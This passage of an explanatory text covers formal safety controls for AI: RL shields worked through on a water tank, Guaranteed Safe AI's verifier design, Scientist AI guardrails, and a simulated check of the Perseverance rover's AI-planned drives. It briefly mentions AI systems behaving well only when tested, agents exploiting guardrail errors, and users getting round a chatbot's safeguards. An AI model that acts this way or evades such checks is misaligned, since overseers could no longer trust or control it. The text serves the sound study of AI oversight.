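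Their example is a hot-water tank that holds 100 litres. A learner controls the inlet valve and tries to save energy, although nobody knows exactly how the heater's consumption depends on the water level. The model contains only what the engineers do know. Between 0 and 1 litres flow out each second, and between 1 and 2 litres flow in while the valve is open. The rule is that the tank must never run dry or overflow, and that the valve must keep each new setting for at least three seconds, to limit wear. In temporal logic, a notation for rules about time, the part about the water is

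G(level > 0) ∧ G(level < 100),

where G means "always". In whole litres, the level has to stay between 1 and 99. The solver works backwards from the states that break the rule:

1. Suppose the valve is open and has to stay open for one more second. At 98 litres, the level could reach 100. The tank hasn't overflowed yet, but the learner can no longer rule it out, so this state is lost.
2. If the valve has to stay open for two more seconds, 96 litres could become 98 with one second to go. So 96 is lost too.
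3. Opening a closed valve at 94 litres could lead to 96 with two seconds to go, so the shield blocks it. At 93 litres, the worst case is 95, then 97, then 99, and the learner can then close the valve in time.

In general, the solver starts with W₀, the set of all states that don't break the rule, and repeats

Wₖ₊₁ = {s in Wₖ : some action in s has all its possible results in Wₖ}

until nothing changes. The shield allows an action only if all its possible results are in the final set. The tank problem has 602 states, and computing the shield took less than a second. When the valve is free to change, the rules come out as follows:

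| Valve | Level | What the shield does |
|---|---|---|
| Closed | 94 or more | Blocks opening |
| Closed | 1 | Forces opening |
| Open | Below 4 | Blocks closing |
| Open | 98 or more | Forces closing |

Within these limits, the learner can choose any action. Alshiekh and colleagues prove that a shield blocks an action only if the action could lead to a violation in some environment consistent with the model.

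Sifakis (2026), in *Bringing AI to Autonomous Systems*, distinguishes invariant goals, which must always hold, from transient goals, which are finished once the agent reaches them. A shield enforces invariant goals and leaves transient ones to the policy. A shield could have kept the CoinRun agent away from the obstacles, but the agent would still have run past the coin.

#### Before or after the learner

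A shield can give the learner a list of safe actions to choose from, or it can replace any unsafe action the learner chooses. The second method also works with a policy that is already trained.

If the policy is still learning when the shield replaces an action, designers have to decide what reward to assign to the action the policy chose. They can penalise it, which discourages unsafe choices but doesn't guarantee that they disappear. Or they can give it the reward the replacement earned, but then the policy may keep choosing unsafe actions because it isn't penalised for them. With either method, the shield has to stay on after training.

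A shield's advantage over a penalty alone is greatest during training. The delivery robot had to break vases to learn about the penalty, but a shielded robot can explore without entering V, as long as someone has written a rule about vases.

#### The experiments

Alshiekh and colleagues tried shields on four kinds of task:

| Task | Safety rule | Result with the shield | Result without it |
|---|---|---|---|
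| Robot visiting marked regions in two grids | Don't hit walls or another robot; in one grid, don't stay on a bomb for more than two steps | No violations, and usually faster learning | Violations during training |
| Simulated car driving round a block | Don't hit a wall | No crashes, and faster learning | Still crashing at the end |
| Seaquest, an Atari submarine game | Surface before the oxygen runs out, but not with plenty of oxygen and no rescued divers | No violations | About the same score |
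| Water tank | As above | Reached the best policy sooner | Reached it later |

In the grids, part of the gain in speed came from letting the robot rank up to three actions, from which the shield picked the first safe one. The robot then updated its estimates for several actions in one step. In the larger grid, only the version with three ranked actions and no penalty for replaced actions found the shortest path. Penalties led the robot to a worse route, so even a correct shield can distort learning if designers handle the rewards badly.

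These tests favoured shields in two ways. In the grids, the model of the environment was exact. In Seaquest, the learner played from screen images, but the shield read the depth, oxygen and number of divers directly from the game's memory. A shield on a real submarine would need sensors for these, and a wrong reading could lead the shield to allow an unsafe action.

#### What the guarantee depends on

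If the tank's pipe could deliver 3 litres per second instead of 2, opening the valve at 93 litres could bring the level to 102. The shield would allow it, because its model rules out such a flow. The solver's calculation counts any observation that contradicts the model as a win for the learner, since the shield only has to work where the model holds. A shield built directly from this calculation therefore blocks nothing after such an observation, when people might need it most.

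The model can be much cruder than the real environment as long as it errs on the side of caution, so a shield is much easier to write than a full simulator. The tank's model, for example, gives a range for the inflow and leaves out the heater. But a model that is too cautious makes the shield block useful actions. The method fails for a game like Go. Someone could write the rule "never lose a large ring of stones", but finding all the positions from which KataGo can obey it would mean solving a large part of the game.

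#### Shields with probabilities

If every action carries some small risk, no state is completely safe and an ordinary shield would block every action. Probabilistic shields instead use a model with probabilities and block an action only if its risk exceeds a set limit. Designers have to choose that limit with the whole run in mind. If the limit is a 1% risk of an accident per action, the chance of getting through 100 actions safely can be as low as 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 37%.

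People may also not know the right numbers for the model. Feng, Zhu and colleagues (2025), in *Adaptive Shielding via Parametric Safety Proofs*, let an expert leave unknown quantities in the model as parameters and prove the shield safe in terms of them. The agent estimates the parameters while it runs, and the shield becomes less restrictive as the estimates improve. For the tank, suppose the engineers know only that the inflow is at most 4 litres per second. Three seconds could then add 12 litres, so the shield has to block opening above 87. If measurements show that the inflow never exceeds 2, the limit can rise to 93. However, the guarantee becomes probabilistic, because the estimates from measurements can be wrong.

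### Guaranteed Safe AI

Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues (2024), in *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI*, propose a similar division of labour for AI in general, including systems far more capable than people. The 17 authors include Yoshua Bengio, Stuart Russell and Max Tegmark. Their design has three parts besides the AI system itself:

- A **world model** predicts how the system's outputs would affect the world.
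- A **safety specification** defines which effects are acceptable.
- A **verifier** produces a proof that the system meets the specification in the world model, or a reliable upper limit on the probability that it doesn't.

The AI system can be an unreadable network, since only its outputs need to pass the verifier. Dalrymple and colleagues point out that an automated planner doesn't need a separate verifier, because it builds plans that meet the specification from the start.

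They rank the options for each part by how much safety each would provide if it worked. These are some of the levels:

| Part | Weak | Stronger | Strongest |
|---|---|---|---|
| World model | A trained black-box simulator (level 1) | Cause-and-effect models that experts have fully audited (level 3) | None needed, because the specification holds in every possible world (level 5) |
| Safety specification | People's overall impressions (level 1) | Hand-written rules for limited properties (level 3) | Everything people might want in every context (level 7) |
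| Verifier | Improvised tests (level 1) | Tests with a known limit on what they have missed (level 8) | A proof short enough for people to read (level 10) |

Dreamer's learned model would be at level 1. For a strong guarantee, Dalrymple and colleagues want a verifier at level 8 or above.

#### The case for it

Dalrymple and colleagues start from the limits of testing. OpenAI spent months evaluating ChatGPT, yet users got around its safeguards within a day of its release. Tests also can't rule out that a system behaves well only when it recognises a test. The paper compares this with bridge-building. About a quarter of the bridges built in the 1870s collapsed within ten years, but the rate fell below 0.4% per decade once engineers had a better theory.

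They also argue that a world model may be much easier to understand than a policy. For example, the rules of chess fit on a page, but nobody can write down a readable policy that plays chess well. Similarly, a few hundred lines of code can check even a proof that was very hard to find, so people would have to trust only the checker, not the AI system that found the proof.

AI systems could do most of the work. A language model could write a world model as a program in a readable language for experts to audit. AI systems could also propose and criticise specifications, and find cases where two candidate specifications conflict, for people to resolve. Much of this work could be reused for the next AI system, whereas tests must be redone for each one.

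This is the most attractive part of the proposal, but auditing will be difficult. Language models often leave out preconditions when they write PDDL, and these omissions would be even harder to find in a world model of a power grid or hospital, which would be far longer than a planning domain with ten actions.

Dalrymple and colleagues don't expect an accurate model of people's behaviour. They suggest that the model should list what a person might do without giving probabilities, as the tank's model gives a range for the inflow, and that the verifier should check every possibility. This works if some action is safe whatever people do, but if the list is very broad, there may be no such action.

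To the objection that the world is too complicated to model, they reply that a guarantee can allow for errors in the model. If the model is wrong with probability at most ε at each step, a system that provably keeps its rule in the model keeps it in reality over n steps with probability at least

(1 − ε)ⁿ.

With an error rate of one in a million per step, a system would get through 1,000 steps safely at least 99.9% of the time. At one in a thousand, the guarantee drops to 37%. Sifakis says that safety-critical systems need failure rates of around 10⁻⁸ per hour. If each step takes a second, the formula would require an error rate ε of about three in a trillion. Nobody could establish such a low rate by observing how often the model is wrong, so the most dangerous uses would need an argument based on how the model was built.

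Dalrymple and colleagues also reply that an AI system has to predict the world well to carry out a complicated, dangerous plan, so if such systems are possible, good enough world models are too. But this doesn't mean people could read those models. A dangerous system's world model might be inside a network that nobody can audit, and a model can be good enough to make one plan work without covering every way other plans could do harm.

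#### What a proof can cover

Critics of the proposal object that a proof about symbols applies to the world only as far as the symbols describe it. For example, engineers used formal verification to check the design of a computer that helped NASA's Perseverance rover land on Mars in 2021. The proof covered the computer's logic, but not the parachute, the weather or a faulty transistor. Manufacturers of self-driving cars also use formal methods, but no car comes with a proof that it won't crash.

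The disagreement is sharpest over biology. Dalrymple and colleagues suggest an AI system that designs or screens DNA and can verify that the risk of harmful uses of a sequence stays below a set limit. This requires a model of what a sequence would do in a human body. In 2022, researchers simulated 20 minutes of a single cell's life, using a cell with a deliberately minimal set of genes. A human body has about 36 trillion cells, most of them far more complicated. Someone would also have to measure the body's starting state in enough detail. In a talk called *Formal Verification is Overrated*, Zac Hatfield-Dodds says that this demands "a thousand years of progress in microbiology". He likes the idea of using AI to write verified software, but doesn't consider it a substitute for making AI systems themselves safe. He also expects that developers who restricted themselves to verified tools would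 lose out to those who built general AI.

Defenders reply that nobody has to verify arbitrary systems, because engineers can design new ones to be easy to verify. They also expect AI to make proofs much easier to produce. Tegmark describes a toy example in his talk *Provably Safe AI*. After a network learned to add numbers, an automated method turned the learned algorithm into Python code, and his team proved that the code adds any numbers correctly, not just those in the training data. This example needs no world model, because addition has an exact definition. Critics accept that AI will help with proofs but doubt it will provide the missing models of biology and society until it is as capable as the systems people want to control.

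Critics also ask how anyone could know that a physical machine matches the one described in the proof. Its maker may have added a back door, or its chips may have a defect. Dalrymple and colleagues acknowledge that attackers have broken into formally verified systems by tampering with the hardware. They suggest building systems from simple verified components, including sensors that erase their secret keys when someone opens them. Such components would help, but somebody would still have to inspect them.

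Both sides are partly right, because they often have different specifications in mind. Dalrymple and colleagues also list more modest goals, such as a DNA synthesiser that can't make certain pathogens, or a computer that nobody can log into without the right credentials. A synthesiser that checks each order against a list of forbidden sequences needs no model of the human body. It will miss a dangerous sequence that isn't on the list, as the delivery robot's planner missed the vase, but engineers could plausibly prove that it refuses every sequence on the list.

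The same applies to AI agents that use computers. A verifier would need a model of every server an agent could reach, including undiscovered bugs, to prove that the agent never damages anyone else's server. Engineers need to model only the boundary of a test network to prove that the agent can't connect to anything outside it. The break-in at Hugging Face shows that such a proof would be well worth having, but it doesn't help with an agent that has to use the internet to do its job.

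#### When the model turns out to be wrong

Besides the proof, Dalrymple and colleagues want a monitor that watches for signs that the world model is wrong and switches the AI system off if it finds any. Switching off a car's controller on a motorway would be dangerous, so a simpler backup system has to take over and bring the car to a safe stop. The backup needs its own specification and world model, with weaker assumptions, because it has to work when the main model has failed.

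The tank's shield stops protecting the tank once the model fails. A monitor could cover that case by detecting an inflow of 3 litres per second and closing the valve, but it works only for errors that produce some visible sign before the damage is done.

The UK's Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA) began funding work on this approach in 2024 through Safeguarded AI, a £59 million programme that Dalrymple designed. The programme aimed to build a "gatekeeper", an AI system that uses a world model and proofs to decide whether other AI systems may act.

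### Scientist AI: a learned model without goals

In February 2025, Bengio and colleagues proposed Scientist AI, a design that relies much more on learning. One part generates theories that could explain the available data, and another uses them to answer questions with probabilities. Because the system isn't trained to pursue goals or act in the world, the researchers hope it can give honest predictions, with no incentive to influence what happens next.

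Such a system could act as a guardrail for an agent that does have goals. Before the agent acts, the guardrail estimates the probability that the action will cause harm, and blocks it if the estimate is too high. Suppose the data leave two theories standing. One has a probability of 90% and gives the action a 0.1% chance of causing harm. The other has a probability of 10% and gives it a 20% chance. The overall risk is

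0.9 × 0.001 + 0.1 × 0.2 ≈ 0.021,

or about 2%. With a limit of 1%, the guardrail blocks the action, although the likeliest theory rates it as safe. A network that had learned only the likeliest theory would have let it through.

Bengio also co-wrote *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI*, which discusses an earlier version of his approach and places its world model at level 2. This is below models that experts have fully audited, but the model could move up if it passed further checks. The approaches differ mainly in the reason for trusting the model. An auditor can object to a particular assumption in a world model, whereas confidence in Scientist AI comes mostly from the training method, which should bring the network's probabilities closer to the correct ones with more computing power. Dalrymple and colleagues add that training can encourage theories that people can read, so the two approaches can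 overlap.

An agent that trains against a guardrail could learn to exploit its errors by finding harmful actions that the guardrail wrongly rates as safe, just as the controller that Ha and Schmidhuber trained inside a model of Doom learned to exploit the model's errors. Keeping several theories should help unless they all share the same mistake, because a harmful action would then have to be rated safe under every plausible theory.

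Even with the goals removed, people still have to define harm and set the limit. As Sifakis says of world models generally, predicting what might happen doesn't settle what an agent should do. If people defined harm wrongly, the guardrail wouldn't catch the error, just as training doesn't catch a wrong reward.

### Perseverance: a generated route and a simulated check

On 8 and 10 December 2025, the Perseverance rover drove on Mars along routes that a generative AI model had planned. The process resembled these proposals because engineers checked a trained network's output against a separate model before the rover moved. *NASA’s Perseverance Rover Completes First AI-Planned Drive on Mars* (NASA Jet Propulsion Laboratory, 2026) gives the distances as 210 and 246 metres. The laboratory operates the rover and ran the demonstration with Anthropic, whose Claude models planned the routes.

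Signals take too long to reach Mars for anyone to steer the rover directly, so human planners normally study the terrain and mark waypoints no more than 100 metres apart, and the rover drives from one to the next. For these two drives, Claude used orbital images and slope data to identify hazards such as boulder fields and sand ripples, then produced a continuous path with waypoints. Anthropic's *Claude AI Powers NASA's First AI-Planned Mars Rover Drive* adds that the model built the path from ten-metre segments, criticised and revised its own work, and wrote the commands in the rover's markup language.

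JPL's engineers then ran the commands through a "digital twin", a virtual replica of the rover, and checked more than 500,000 telemetry variables before sending anything to Mars. According to Anthropic, the mission uses this simulation every day, and it predicted the rover's positions and any hazards along the way. So the simulation didn't come from the network it was checking. If Claude had invented a command or sent the rover up too steep a slope, the simulation could have revealed it.

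The simulation was a test of two particular routes, not a proof. The engineers checked many variables, but that doesn't establish how closely the simulated ground matched the real ground. The match matters because sand is difficult to judge. Another NASA rover, Spirit, drove into a sand trap in 2009 and never got out.

Anthropic reports that the engineers made only minor changes. In one narrow corridor, images from the rover's own cameras showed the sand ripples on either side more clearly than the orbital images did, so the drivers divided the route there more finely. Claude had not seen the ground-level images. This correction came from people with better information about the terrain, not from the simulation. Perseverance's own navigation system also steers it around obstacles between waypoints, so a poor waypoint would not necessarily have caused an accident.

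Anthropic says the engineers expect this method to halve route-planning time, but Anthropic also made the model that planned the routes. Two successful drives are too few to show how often the model's routes would be unsafe. The model doesn't have to be reliable by itself, though, because the simulation or a driver can catch a bad route before the commands leave Earth, and then only planning time is lost. Remote Agent made its plans on board and had no such check between planning and acting.
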